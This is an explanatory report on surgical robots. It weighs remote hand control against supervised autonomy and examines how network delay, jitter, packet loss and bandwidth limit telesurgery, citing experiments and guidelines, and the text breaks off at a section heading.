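# Supervised autonomy and remote teleoperation in medical robots: how communication limits affect which comes first

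## Remote control, supervised autonomy and the claim about bandwidth

A surgical robot is a set of motorised arms that hold instruments and a camera inside a patient's body. In most operations that use one, the surgeon sits at a console, watches a magnified picture from the camera and moves a pair of hand controllers, and the arms only reproduce those movements. Engineers call this leader–follower control. It is a form of teleoperation, in which a person's hand movements continuously drive the robot, whether from across the room or from another city.

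The ordinary operating-room robot is therefore already teleoperated, over a few metres of cable. The best known is the da Vinci, made by Intuitive Surgical in California. Cepolina and Razzoli (2022), in *An introductory review of robotically assisted surgical systems*, report more than 5,500 in place by 2020 and over seven million operations. When a long-distance network replaces the cable, so that surgeon and patient are at different sites, the procedure is called telesurgery. In 2001 a surgeon in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg this way. In May 2026, according to Yadav, Balkhy and Gundeti (2026), in *From the operating room to the cloud*, a surgeon in Georgetown, Guyana, freed an artery from the chest wall of a patient in Indore, India, nearly 20,000 km away. Such operations remain rare compared with local ones, and *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic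 surgical operability via brain activity* (2025) states that long-distance telesurgery is not routine.

In supervised autonomy, the robot plans and performs a step itself while a clinician approves it, monitors it and can stop it. Several researchers think supervised robots suit places with weak communications because the clinician sends decisions rather than a stream of hand movements. It is unclear whether such robots will reach those places before telesurgery does.

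### One wound, four kinds of control

*Robot Autonomy for Surgery*, by Michael Yip and Nikhil Das, sorts surgical robots into four groups: direct control, shared control, supervised autonomy and full autonomy. Closing a wound with a running suture, a single thread looped along the cut, shows how they differ. The surgeon or the robot has to choose where each stitch enters, drive a curved needle through both edges, pull the thread to the right tension and tie it off.

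Under direct control, the surgeon does all of this through the robot, which turns the needle as the surgeon's wrist turns. Software converts the intended movement of the tool into movements of the robot's many joints, but *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017) points out that the surgeon never sees this conversion. If the connection fails halfway through a stitch, the robot has no further commands to follow.

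With shared control, the surgeon steers the needle throughout, while software adjusts, limits or completes part of the motion. The software might hold the needle to a planned arc or stop it from moving too far from the wound's edge. Engineers call this kind of boundary a virtual fixture.

In supervised autonomy, the robot does the stitching, and the surgeon gives a handful of instructions during an operation instead of making thousands of small hand movements. The surgeon marks where the line of stitches should run, or approves a line that the robot proposes, and then watches the robot sew. The surgeon can stop the robot, have it redo a stitch or take over.

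A fully autonomous robot would decide that the wound needed closing, choose a method and close it without anyone's approval. In 2017 Yip and Das did not expect robots to perform whole operations this way in the near future. They thought it more feasible to automate smaller tasks within an operation, such as suturing or cutting out tissue.

### The scale from 0 to 5

Many papers use a finer scale that Yang, Cambias and colleagues proposed in *Medical robotics* (2017), by analogy with the levels of automation for road vehicles. Suturing is their own example for Level 2. The other entries in the last column apply the same task to the other levels.

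| Level | Name | Who does what | Closing a wound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands | The surgeon makes every stitch through the robot |
| 1 | Robot assistance | The human has continuous control; the robot gives mechanical guidance | Software keeps the needle inside a boundary |
| 2 | Task autonomy | The human starts a specific task; the robot performs it while the human monitors | The surgeon marks the line and the robot sews |
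| 3 | Conditional autonomy | The robot generates strategies; the human selects or approves one | The robot offers several ways to close and the surgeon picks |
| 4 | High autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision | The robot chooses how to close, as a trainee surgeon would under a senior one |
| 5 | Full autonomy | The robot needs no human | The robot performs the whole operation, closure included |

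Direct control corresponds to Level 0, shared control to Level 1 and full autonomy to Level 5. Supervised autonomy roughly covers Levels 2 to 4. The match is imperfect because a Level 3 robot may be only loosely supervised once the surgeon has approved its plan.

The boundary between Levels 1 and 2 matters most for a communication link. Yang and colleagues describe the operator's control as continuous below that boundary and discrete above it. Continuous control needs an unbroken stream of signals in both directions, whereas a discrete command such as "sew along this line" can arrive half a second late and still be right, provided the tissue has not moved.

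Neither scheme covers distance. Yadav and colleagues treat distance and machine autonomy as separate axes. This is useful because a surgeon can steer a robot by hand from across an ocean, and a supervised robot can work in the same room as its supervisor without a network.

### The claim, step by step

Bandwidth, strictly, is how much data a link carries per second. The claim about bandwidth usually takes in the rest of a link's quality too, above all latency (the delay between the surgeon's movement and the sight of its result) and interruptions. Set out in full, it runs:

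1. Steering a robot by hand needs a link that is continuous, fast and reliable.
2. Supervising a robot needs less from the link.
3. Some places that lack surgeons also lack good links.
4. Robots can perform some steps of a procedure safely under supervision.
5. So supervised procedures should arrive in those places before remote hand control does.

"First" has two readings. It could mean first anywhere, as a statement about the history of medicine. For surgery at a distance that is already false, since surgeons have completed hundreds of remote operations by hand control and a randomised trial has tested telesurgery over good networks, while Yadav and colleagues find that the evidence for autonomous surgery is still mostly preclinical. (Inside a single room the order is less clear: Yang and colleagues judged in 2017 that some devices had already reached Level 3.)

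The claim could also mean that supervised autonomy comes first where links are poor. The premises support only this reading, because they give no reason to expect supervised autonomy to come first in a city hospital with fibre. A successful remote operation over a good network is not evidence against it. The claim, read this way, would be false if hand control entered regular use at some poorly connected site before any supervised procedure did, or if robots at such sites skipped supervision altogether.

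### How well the premises hold

The least disputed part of the claim is that hand control needs a good link. *Telemedicine Applications in the Era of COVID-19* contrasts telesurgery with other telemedicine, which can tolerate gaps in the flow of data. A surgeon who sees the patient late may make the wrong movement if, for example, a vessel has started to bleed in the interval. Cardullo, Lewis and Panfilov, in *Telerobotic Surgery*, a chapter published by NASA, add that people who control machines through long delays tend to move, stop to see what happened, and move again. This may be acceptable for a rover on the Moon, but they consider it unacceptable in surgery. The acceptable delay depends on the task, and some successful operations on patients used links far better than a battlefield is likely to offer. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a systematic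 review, cites a multicentre series in which the signal's round trip between sites averaged 38 milliseconds.

The premise that supervision needs less from the link is harder to assess. The most direct support comes from *SARTRES* (Rahman, Balakuntala and colleagues, 2021), which describes a system that lets the surgeon work at a familiar console but does not transmit the surgeon's movements. The task was peg transfer, a training exercise in which trainees pass small objects from hand to hand and place them on pegs. The team divided it into seven elementary actions, such as "approach", "align and grasp" and "lift". Software at the console recognises which action the surgeon is performing and sends only its name and a few details, such as which peg to aim for. The robot finds the objects with its own camera and carries out the action.

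To measure the saving, Rahman and colleagues compressed both kinds of message and compared their sizes. They defined

degree of autonomy = 1 − (compressed size of the action commands ÷ compressed size of the full hand movements)

and obtained an average of 99.33%, so the commands took up less than one per cent of the data that the movements would have needed. The robot paid for this in reliability. It executed single actions correctly 86% of the time but completed the whole task only 53.9% of the time, with plastic pegs and no patient.

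The formula also counts only the traffic going to the robot, but most of the data in telesurgery is video coming back. A clinician who has to watch every stitch needs that video even when the robot is doing the stitching. Rahman and colleagues avoid the problem by having the surgeon work with a simulated copy of the scene, which the robot updates with reports of its state. But hand control can use the same method. *RoboTwin* (2025) describes a system in which the operator manipulates a digital twin, a computer model of the remote scene, and the remote site sends the coordinates of known objects instead of full video. This cut the bandwidth requirement about 25-fold while a human stayed at the controls. Some of the saving credited to autonomy therefore comes from replacing video with a model. The model is useful only if it represents the tissue accurately, which is harder for a bleeding wound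 than for pegs because the wound changes shape.

How much supervision a robot needs also depends on the task. *Communication Modalities for Supervised Teleoperation in Highly Dexterous Tasks* (2017) found in two surgical experiments that a simple horizontal incision went best when the robot worked largely alone. On more complex tasks, more human engagement improved performance but increased completion time. Demands on the communication link would presumably rise with the difficulty of the surgery.

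Places that lack surgeons often lack bandwidth too, but not always. The University of Illinois Chicago is working on telesurgery for the US Navy. In UIC Today's *UIC and UI Health*, Bartlett, a member of the team, describes a plan for surgeons at the Walter Reed military hospital to operate by robot and satellite on sailors who stay aboard their ships. The experiments so far have used cadavers. If the plan works, it will bring hand control to the sort of place where, according to the claim, supervision should come first.

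Whether robots can do the necessary steps safely depends on which steps those are. *Final Report for the Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (Wachs, 2026) reports that surgeons, engineers and US research officials met in Indianapolis in December 2025 and sorted surgical tasks by how soon they expected robots to manage them. They put camera control, needle placement, bone cutting and suturing along a set path in the short term, and control of bleeding and dissection of soft tissue in the long term. This is awkward for the claim, since stopping bleeding is the most urgent task for a surgeon near a battlefield. The US defence research agency DARPA has a programme aimed at that problem.

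The argument also assumes that nobody finds another way to handle delay. Cardullo and colleagues proposed one in which the surgeon would operate on a simulator that predicts how the robot and organs will behave and corrects itself as the delayed images arrive. A controller beside the patient would guard against errors with simple rules, such as stopping a sharp instrument within 5 mm of the common bile duct unless the surgeon has sent an override. The surgeon still controls the instrument, so this is shared control and not supervised autonomy. ARCLab's *AI for Remote Robotic Telesurgery* objects to autonomy more directly, calling semi-automation too great a technological and ethical burden for commercial surgical robots to take on. Yip, who co-authored the four-part scheme, leads ARCLab, which has looked for ways around delay that keep the surgeon in control.

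### Who makes the argument, and for what

The idea is older than most surgical robots. *Haptics and Supervisory Control in Telesurgery*, from 1997, reports experiments on how to divide an operation under time delay. The surgeon performed some tasks by remote hand control, a computer at the patient's side performed others, and an untrained assistant performed others with second-by-second guidance from the surgeon. Later versions of the argument tend to leave out the assistant, even though a person beside the patient is another alternative to remote hand control.

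Rahman and colleagues give the clearest modern statement of the claim about bandwidth. They hold that high latency, limited transmission rates and intermittent connections make direct control impractical in austere settings, and that more autonomy is the answer. They call a semi-autonomous robot a "viable predecessor" to the fully autonomous surgeon, which they considered out of reach. They do not predict that it will come into use before telesurgery, although that follows easily enough from their view of direct control.

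Participants in the Indianapolis workshop reached a similar position, partly for a different reason. They expected field care to combine robots that perform structured subtasks with remote experts who keep control of critical decisions. They suggested that one expert might direct several robots at once in a mass-casualty event. This argument rests on the shortage of experts, so it would hold even with a perfect network. Wachs also records a proposal for places with no signal, in which the robot would project step-by-step guidance onto the patient for a medic to follow.

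Other authors see autonomy as a later stage than hand control or as a backup to it. Yadav and colleagues expect the remote surgeon to change from operator to supervisor as robots take over well-defined subtasks. *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Intervention Robots* (2026), a review of robots that steer catheters through blood vessels, treats autonomous navigation as a possible safety fallback if the connection drops while a device is inside the brain's blood vessels.

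Hamilton (2024), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence in Surgery*, starts from much the same facts about remote places but foresees fully autonomous surgical robots on battlefields, in disaster areas and in space, where distance may put a patient beyond the reach of any human surgeon. There is some logic to this, because remote supervision also needs a link, though with less bandwidth, and if the link fails completely, neither a remote supervisor nor a remote operator can intervene. The case for remote supervision therefore applies to a middle range of connections, which are too poor for a surgeon to control the robot directly but good enough for the surgeon to approve its actions and stop it in time. With poorer connections, the supervisor has to be at the bedside or the robot has to work unsupervised. The workshop's participants doubted that robots were ready to work unsupervised,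 citing the lack of good trauma data and of any agreed measure of a machine's surgical competence.

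## How a network link enters the surgeon's control loop

Whether a connection is too poor for hand control depends on the steps between the surgeon's movement and the picture of the instrument. When the surgeon moves a hand controller 5 mm to the left, sensors measure its position at regular intervals, and the console sends each measurement to the patient's side in a packet, a small block of data. A computer there converts the movement into joint angles, and the robot's motors turn. A camera inside the patient records the instrument moving. An encoder compresses the picture, the network carries it back, a decoder unpacks it and a monitor displays it. The surgeon can't see whether the instrument went too far until the picture appears.

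Each stage takes time, and the surgeon experiences the total:

latency = sampling + outward trip + robot motion + camera + encoding + return trip + decoding + display

The outward and return trips make up the round-trip time. The rest comes from equipment.

Morohashi, Hakamada and colleagues (2021), in *Social implementation of a remote surgery system in Japan*, measured the video delay on a fibre line between two hospitals 150 km apart. The camera and monitor took 29 ms, and the encoder and decoder took 61 ms. The network's round trip was 4 ms, so sending the picture one way added about 2 ms. The total delay from camera lens to screen, called glass-to-glass time, was therefore 92 ms. The team could not measure the delay on the commands, so the full latency was somewhat longer.

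The network can be an even smaller part of the total. *A long distance telesurgical demonstration on robotic surgery phantoms over 5G* (Moustris, Tzafestas and Konstantinidis, 2023) describes a surgeon connected to a robot nearly 300 km away in Athens. A signal took 18 ms to travel from the controllers to the robot and back, but the picture took 350 ms from camera to monitor, partly because the team streamed it through Zoom. The shares were closer in the New York–Strasbourg operation of 2001, where the network took 78–80 ms and video coding 70 ms of a total of 155 ms, according to *Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications* (Qureshi, Manalastas and colleagues, 2022).

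Published latencies are hard to compare because they cover different parts of the total delay. *TeleMultiStream* (2026), a system that sends video from a robot to a headset, measures latency in software, starting when the camera delivers a finished frame and stopping before the headset's screen lights up. This excludes the time spent capturing and displaying the image, which only an external optical measurement can include. A network ping excludes all delay from the cameras, encoders and screens.

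### Four faults that pass for low bandwidth

A link that people describe as having poor bandwidth may have too little capacity, a long delay, jitter (delay that varies from packet to packet) or packet loss. Bandwidth measures only the capacity. Deng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, built a test bench that sets all four separately, and used it to imitate five kinds of connection:

| Imitated link | Capacity (Mbps) | One-way delay (ms) | Jitter (ms) | Packet loss |
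|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital network | 100 | 3 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Urban 5G | 20 | 35 | 8 | 0.5% |
| Rural 4G | 5 | 150 | 30 | 2% |
| Low-orbit satellite | 30 | 30 | 10 | 1.5% |
| Geostationary satellite | 10 | 600 | 50 | 0.5% |

The geostationary link has twice the capacity of rural 4G and a quarter of its packet loss, but four times the delay. Deng and colleagues impaired only the video and sent the commands over a clean cable, so the delay in the table is nearly all the delay the network added. Operators also failed in different ways on each link. Over rural 4G, they often lost sight of the instrument's tip because the picture was degraded. Over the geostationary link, they acted on an outdated picture, and over the low-orbit link, their problems came in bursts.

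### Capacity and video

Video takes most of the link's capacity. Moustris and colleagues used a camera that produces 25 frames a second, each 1,920 × 1,080 pixels at 20 bits per pixel, or about 1,040 Mbps. They compressed this more than 500-fold, to 2 Mbps or less.

Motion commands use much less bandwidth than video. *Telesurgery of Microscopic Micromanipulator System “NeuRobot” in Neurosurgery* describes a robot that received 20 packets per second, each of 400 bytes, for a total of 64 kilobits per second, compared with 1,920 for the video. If the surgeon still watched live video on such a link, the 99% saving on commands that Rahman and colleagues measured would cut total traffic by only about 3%.

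When the video is too large for the line, the shortage of capacity can appear as delay, lost frames or a worse picture, depending on how engineers have set up the system. Suppose an encoder produces 12 Mbps and the line carries 10. The surplus waits in a queue in the network equipment, and the queue grows by 2 megabits every second. After one second, a new packet waits 0.2 seconds, and after five seconds it waits a full second. Once the queue is full, the equipment discards packets and parts of the picture never arrive. The encoder can prevent this by compressing harder, but the picture then loses detail.

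When Morohashi and colleagues reduced the capacity of a Japanese fibre line to 5 Mbps in their 2021 experiment, the main effect was a worse picture. The round-trip delay stayed at 4 ms, but packets were lost and some surgeons found the images hard to see. The team recommended at least 10 Mbps for the robot used.

Other robots send more data. *Reappraisal of telesurgery in the era of high‐speed, high‐bandwidth, secure communications* describes tests of the hinotori, a Japanese surgical robot, on a 200 Mbps line with the video limited to 120 Mbps. In later tests, described in *Impact of data compression and security devices on telesurgery systems*, Morohashi, Hakamada and colleagues (2025) reduced the hinotori's video to 20 Mbps, and five surgeons working on artificial organs reported no difference in how the robot handled. However, each rated their physical comfort a point or two lower at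 20 Mbps than at the lightest compression they tried. The same team found that a 100 Mbps line was unstable with 80 Mbps of video, because voice, control signals and security traffic also needed bandwidth, and advised keeping at least 25% in reserve. An earlier study had concluded that the hinotori needed at least 150 Mbps for the best performance, but surgeons could operate it over the 100 Mbps line when the video was compressed to 60 Mbps or less.

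### Jitter and packet loss

Long delay shifts every command by the same amount, while jitter changes the spacing between commands and can change their order. *Understanding and Mitigating Network Latency Effect on Teleoperated-Robot with Extended Reality* (Zhang, Liu and Kim, 2025) illustrates the effect with a non-surgical robot arm. If a later hand position arrives before two earlier ones, the arm goes to the later position first and then doubles back. The receiver can hold packets and release them in the right order, but every packet must then wait long enough for the slow ones to arrive, which converts jitter into extra delay.

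Packet loss removes commands altogether. In the same illustration, when the third of five positions never arrives, the arm halts at the second and then moves directly to the fourth. The effect depends on how the robot uses commands. Zhang, Roodabeh and Alemzadeh (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service*, used a simulated surgical robot that adds up small changes in position. If some changes are lost, the instrument ends up short of where the surgeon's hand has gone, and the surgeon has to compensate.

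Packets tend to disappear in bursts. Deng and colleagues represent this with a link that switches between a good state, in which every packet arrives, and a bad state, in which none does. If *p* is the chance that a good link turns bad at the next packet and *r* is the chance that a bad link recovers, then

share of packets lost = p ÷ (p + r)

average length of a burst = 1 ÷ r

In the rural 4G model, *p* is 0.341% and *r* is 16.7%, which gives 2% loss in bursts of about six packets. A burst of that size interrupts control for longer when a robot sends commands less often. The system that Zhang, Roodabeh and Alemzadeh tested sends about 1,000 commands a second, so six missing packets leave a gap of 6 ms. NeuRobot sends 20 a second, so the gap would last 300 ms.

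Packet loss disrupts a disproportionate amount of video. Deng and colleagues' encoder saves capacity by sending a complete picture only once every 15 frames and encoding the frames between as changes from their neighbours. One lost packet can therefore spoil up to 15 frames, or half a second of video. When the decoder cannot rebuild a frame, the display repeats the last good one, so the surgeon sees a motionless instrument even if the real one is still moving.

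### How distance limits fibre and satellites

Engineers can buy capacity, but they cannot make the signal travel faster. Light moves through glass fibre at about 204,000 km per second, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. For two hospitals 2,800 km apart, the shortest possible round trip is

2 × 2,800 km ÷ 204,000 km per second ≈ 27 ms

or about 1 ms for every 100 km between the sites. Real cables take detours and pass through switching equipment, so measured times are longer. The Japanese hospitals 150 km apart could have had a round trip of 1.5 ms and got 4 ms.

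More bandwidth shortens only the time needed to feed data into the line. A 4 Mbps video stream at 30 frames a second averages about 133 kilobits per frame. Each frame takes 13 ms to enter a 10 Mbps line and 0.13 ms to enter a 1,000 Mbps line. Its last bit then takes almost 14 ms to cross 2,800 km of fibre on either line. In Morohashi and colleagues' 2021 measurements, the round trip likewise stayed at 4 ms at 5, 10 and 1,000 Mbps.

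A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator at an altitude of 35,786 km. A command has to go up to the satellite and down to the other hospital, and the picture has to make the same journey back. The round trip is at least 143,000 km and takes about 480 ms at the speed of light, even if the hospitals are neighbours. Qureshi and colleagues report an experiment between two Canadian cities in which the round trip took 580 ms by satellite and 64 ms by wired link. Fibre has a shorter delay over any distance on Earth, because its theoretical round trip is only about 200 ms even between opposite sides of the globe, 20,000 km apart.

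Starlink's low-orbit satellites fly at around 550 km, and a signal's round trip through one can take as little as 7 ms. Most of the delay users measure has other causes. In *A First Look at Starlink In-Flight Performance* (2025), packets from an aircraft took 18 ms to reach the ground network at Frankfurt and another 9 ms on average to reach a Google server. *Starlink in Northern Europe* (2025) reports a median round trip of 85 ms between the Finnish cities of Oulu and Helsinki, compared with 15 ms by land. The Starlink traffic went through ground stations in Germany or Belgium.

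The Japan Surgical Society's *Clinical practice guidelines for telesurgery, 2nd Edition* (Mori, Hirano and colleagues, 2026) allow remote working to add at most 100 ms of delay, counting the network's round trip and the compression and decompression of signals. If the encoder and decoder take 61 ms, as in the 2021 experiment, 39 ms remain for the network. That is enough for almost 4,000 km of perfectly straight fibre, or for the 27 ms from the aircraft to the Google server, but not for the 85 ms from Oulu to Helsinki. Any geostationary link would far exceed this limit. Surgeons can therefore sometimes use hand control at a site without fibre, depending largely on where the site's satellite traffic reaches the ground.

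Low-orbit links also have more jitter than their average latency indicates. *Statistical Characterization and Prediction of E2E Latency over LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) describes a 15-second cycle in Starlink's latency, with spikes when the connection passes from one satellite to another. A two-hour operation would contain 480 such cycles. In tests reported in *StarCast* (2025), Starlink's latency varied much more than that of 5G or indoor Wi-Fi, but at a rural site with an unstable mobile signal, Starlink was steadier than the mobile connection.

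### Why delayed forces are worse than delayed pictures

Some robots use force feedback, also called haptic feedback, to let the surgeon feel what the instrument touches. A sensor measures the force on the instrument, the network carries the reading back, and motors in the hand controller push against the surgeon's hand.

When video arrives late, the surgeon can slow down or stop until it catches up. Delayed force feedback, however, moves the surgeon's hand before they have time to decide how to respond, and the console sends that movement to the robot as a new command. *Stability and Transparency in Mixed Reality Bilateral Human Teleoperation* (2024) notes that even a small delay can destabilise an otherwise stable system of this kind.

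The reason is easiest to see if the tissue behaves like a spring. Let *k* be its stiffness and *x* the depth to which the instrument has pressed. Without delay, the surgeon's hand feels a force of −*kx*, where the minus sign means that the force pushes the hand back out. With a delay of *T* seconds around the loop, the hand feels the force that belonged to an earlier depth. If the hand is moving at speed *v*, that depth differs from the present one by about *vT*, so

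force on the hand ≈ −kx + kTv

The extra part, *kTv*, always pushes in the direction in which the hand is already moving. As the hand goes in, the resistance is too weak, and as it comes out, the push is too strong. Each cycle adds energy, as if someone were pushing a swing. The surgeon's grip and friction in the controller take energy away by opposing the motion with a force *bv*. The shaking dies out only if *b* is larger than *kT*, which means that

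T < b ÷ k

With illustrative values of 5 newtons of braking per metre per second and a tissue stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the delay must stay below 25 ms. For a material five times as stiff, the limit falls to 5 ms. The model is simplified, but it agrees with *Passivity-based control for haptic teleoperation of a legged manipulator* (2021), which lists latency, packet loss, the user's grip, the strength of the feedback and the stiffness of the surroundings among the factors that affect stability.

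Experiments have produced similar figures. Qureshi and colleagues describe tests in Belfast in which people rated the feel of a force-feedback device while researchers varied the network conditions. The results suggested keeping delay below 10 ms and jitter below 3 ms, with about 1,000 updates a second. If the 10 ms is a round trip, the signal could travel about 1,000 km each way through ideal fibre, with no time left for the equipment. In another experiment they review, delays of up to 80 ms were tolerable during gentle movements, but only up to 20 ms during abrupt ones.

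Control software can absorb the surplus energy or predict the force before it arrives. Designers can also leave out force feedback, and many do. Only three of the eight robots in *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Intervention Robots* had it. Without it, the system can tolerate much more delay, but the surgeon has to judge by eye how hard the instrument is pulling.

### When the link drops

The connection may fail completely while the robot is holding a vessel, pulling tissue aside or driving a needle that is halfway through a stitch. Telesurgical robots typically respond by stopping and holding position, which is usually safer than letting go or carrying on. This can still cause harm, because the patient's breathing can move tissue against the stationary instrument.

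The designers also have to choose how long the robot should go without a signal before it treats the link as failed. NeuRobot stops after five missing packets, or 250 ms. An instrument that kept moving at 20 mm per second would travel 5 mm in that time. A shorter wait would reduce that distance but also make the robot halt for brief interruptions that would have ended on their own. When the signal returns, the instrument must not jump to catch up with the surgeon's hands, which may have moved during the gap.

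A second line can prevent the halt. In *Construction of redundant communications to enhance safety against communication interruptions*, Morohashi, Hakamada and colleagues (2023) sent every packet over two fibre lines at once and used whichever copy arrived first. When the faster line failed, a small buffer covered the few milliseconds until the slower copy arrived. During 16 operations on pigs, the team cut or restored a line 175 times. The surgeons reported 15 abnormalities, none of which coincided with a switch. In a separate task, the team cut a line just as a needle made a vein bleed, and all four surgeons stopped the bleeding.

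Sending the same data over two lines doubles the traffic. Both lines in this test came from the same telephone company, so a fault in its network might have disabled both. *Ensuring communication redundancy and establishing a telementoring system for robotic telesurgery* reports that a backup using several carriers is also feasible. A clinic or ship with one satellite terminal has no second line to switch to.

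The Japanese guidelines recommend backup lines from different carriers and require robots to handle interruptions and lost or reordered packets. The console must be able to pass control between the remote and local surgeons, and the local team must be able to finish the operation without the remote surgeon, switching to open surgery if necessary. Mori and colleagues consider surgery with no surgeon at the patient's side technically feasible, but Japan does not allow it.

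## Experiments on delay, bandwidth and data loss in remote surgery

Japan's 100 ms limit on the delay added by remote working is strict. Researchers who have tested surgeons and students under artificial delay have put the acceptable maximum anywhere from 100 to 700 ms, and the choice of limit determines which links a surgeon could use. The Starlink connection between Oulu and Helsinki would add about 146 ms, including encoding and decoding, which exceeds the Japanese limit but meets most of the others. A geostationary link would exceed nearly all of them.

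### How people adapt to delay

Cardullo and colleagues noted that people facing a long delay move, stop to look and move again. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* (Korte, Nair and colleagues, 2014) reports that this move-and-wait strategy emerged when people traced a path with an industrial robot arm under delays of up to 2.5 seconds. Beyond about 1.5 seconds, people kept to the path by pausing, and took longer. The team then imposed a pace and a 90-second limit so that pausing no longer worked. Errors kept growing beyond 1.5 seconds, and some people could not finish.

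Move-and-wait buys accuracy with time. A surgeon freeing a gallbladder from the liver can usually afford this, but a surgeon facing an open artery cannot. The cost is easy to estimate:

time with delay = time without delay + (number of pauses × delay)

A stitch that takes 30 seconds and needs 20 checks by eye would take 36 seconds at a delay of 300 ms.

At shorter delays people keep moving, and the trouble comes at the end of each reach. Fitts' law, a rule from experimental psychology, gives the time a person needs to reach a target:

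time = a + b × log₂(2D ÷ W)

*D* is the distance to the target, *W* is its width, and *a* and *b* are constants for the person and the device. Halving the width or doubling the distance adds *b* seconds. The usual explanation is that people make one fast movement and then correct it by eye, and small targets need more correction. Delay disrupts these corrections because the surgeon sees where the instrument was, not where it is. An instrument moving at 30 mm per second under a 300 ms delay appears 9 mm behind its true position, so it overshoots, comes back and may overshoot again. *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model* (Chia, Suda and colleagues, 2024) cites a review which found that small delays barely changed the time of approach, while longer ones made the instrument oscillate around the target.

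### Thresholds from simulators and early trials

Papers on telesurgery still draw on two experiments, both described by Qureshi and colleagues, that used the dV-Trainer, a virtual-reality simulator for robotic surgeons. In the earlier one, sixteen medical students did dissection and needle-driving exercises while the delay between their movement and its image ranged from 0 to 1,000 ms in steps of 100. They rated the difficulty, security, precision and fluidity of their own work. Performance deteriorated exponentially as the delay grew. The researchers concluded that a delay under 200 ms was ideal, 300 ms was suitable, 400–500 ms might be acceptable, and 600–700 ms was acceptable only for simple, low-risk procedures. From 800 ms, they considered surgery quite difficult.

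The later experiment tested 37 surgeons and scored them with the simulator's scoring system, which counts collisions and dropped objects. Delays of 100–200 ms had no significant effect, but risk rose noticeably above 500 ms. The researchers advised against operating with delays above 700 ms.

The delay bands are less exact than they look, because they come from short exercises on virtual tissue, and other early trials found different limits. A surgeon in Baltimore who guided a robot-held metal pin in Singapore found delays under 700 ms acceptable. Canadian researchers who tried bench exercises and an operation on a pig saw little effect until the round-trip delay passed 400 ms, and set the maximum at about 600 ms. *Optimal Motion Scaling for Delayed Telesurgery* (2025) cites a later series of 108 animal operations conducted over 3,000 km, in which surgeons found the work significantly harder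 above 270 ms. The team that ran the series chose 320 ms as the practical limit.

Physical damage seems to appear at longer delays than slowness does. In a suturing test described in *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization*, stitch quality was already worse at a delay of 300 ms, but tissue began to tear only at 600 ms, in 2 of 15 stitches made without software assistance. At 900 ms, it tore in 7 of 15.

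### A target that moves

Most of these exercises used stationary targets, whereas organs move with the heartbeat and breathing. Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues therefore mounted their tasks on a platform that slid from side to side 12 times a minute with an amplitude of 1 cm (*Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, 2022). Thirty-four people, from students to senior surgeons, did four tasks. In the hardest, they lifted six rings with one instrument, passed them to the other and placed them on numbered rods.

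The ring task took 40.7 seconds without delay, 47.0 at 70 ms and 58.7 at 150 ms. Times at 70 and 100 ms did not differ significantly, but each increase in delay beyond 100 ms made people slower. Faults such as dropped rings increased steeply between 200 and 300 ms.

The team concluded that a delay of up to 100 ms may be acceptable, partly because five experienced robotic surgeons working at that delay matched the times of novices working with none. Matching novices is a modest standard for experienced surgeons. The participants also always worked through the delays from shortest to longest, so they were more practiced when they reached the long ones, and the experiment may understate the harm from long delays.

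Chia and colleagues tested a narrower range of total delays, from 107 to 132 ms. Three surgeons in Singapore sewed and tied knots through a robot about 5,000 km away in Toyoake, Japan, over four network routes, without knowing which route they were using. Median times were 74 or 87 seconds, unrelated to the delay, and the surgeons' ratings did not differ significantly either. With three surgeons and a range of only 25 ms, any effect of delay would have been hard to detect. The team then removed part of the stomach from three live pigs at a delay of 107 ms. The operations took 151 to 203 minutes, with no complications during surgery.

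The tolerable delay also depends on the person's role. *Effects of communication delay in the dual cockpit remote robotic surgery system* reports a test with two linked consoles, one for an instructor and one for the surgeon receiving instruction. The surgeon could follow at delays of 150 ms or more, but the instructor needed a delay below 150 ms. An instructor who corrects movements as they happen is in much the same position as a clinician who supervises a robot stitch by stitch, so supervision may not always allow a longer delay.

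### Cutting the bandwidth

In *Impact of the suboptimal communication network environment on telerobotic surgery performance*, Akasaka, Hakamada and colleagues (2022) tested how a line too narrow for the video affects surgery. Thirteen surgical residents stitched a model intestine through a robot 150 km away, once over a 1 Gbps line and once over the same line cut to 3 Mbps. Seven began with the fast setting and six with the slow one. The robot's video needed 5.2 Mbps, but the encoder reserved 1 Mbps for the commands, so the 3 Mbps setting left 2 Mbps for the video.

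| | 1 Gbps | 3 Mbps |
|---|---|---|
| Network round trip | 4 ms | 4 ms |
| Delay from camera to monitor | 92 ms | 92 ms |
| Average packet loss | 0.042% | 4.82% |
| Time to finish the stitches | 350 s | 386 s |
| Travel of right-hand instrument | 3,787 mm | 4,064 mm |
| Rise in fatigue score (0 to 10 scale) | 0.68 | 1.37 |

All 13 residents finished the task. They noticed no change in delay or in how the robot handled, but some saw a coarse or doubled picture, and they rated the three-dimensional view lower. They worked about 10% more slowly and tired more. Two expert robotic surgeons scored the residents' skill and found no significant difference between the lines. The task lasted about six minutes, and the extra fatigue might matter more over an operation of several hours.

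In a 2021 test by Morohashi and colleagues, packet loss at 5 Mbps did not significantly increase errors, so a small bandwidth shortfall does not always cause measurable harm.

Extra bandwidth makes no difference once a line can carry the video. In *Reappraisal of telesurgery in the era of high‐speed, high‐bandwidth, secure communications*, ten surgeons used the hinotori robot to move small blocks on a rocking board over lines of 200, 100, 80 and 70 Mbps. Speed, errors and picture ratings did not differ significantly between the lines. The system used 145 Mbps on the 200 Mbps line, so the encoder presumably compressed the video more on the others.

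The same team then compared remote with local operation on the 200 Mbps line, which added 29 ms of delay. Eleven surgeons took 1,247 seconds to remove a model gallbladder remotely and 1,156 seconds locally, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They took 610 seconds to stitch a model intestine remotely and 599 seconds locally. The surgeons rated the remote picture slightly lower on one of two scales, which the team attributed to compression because the line had lost no packets.

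### Damage to the commands

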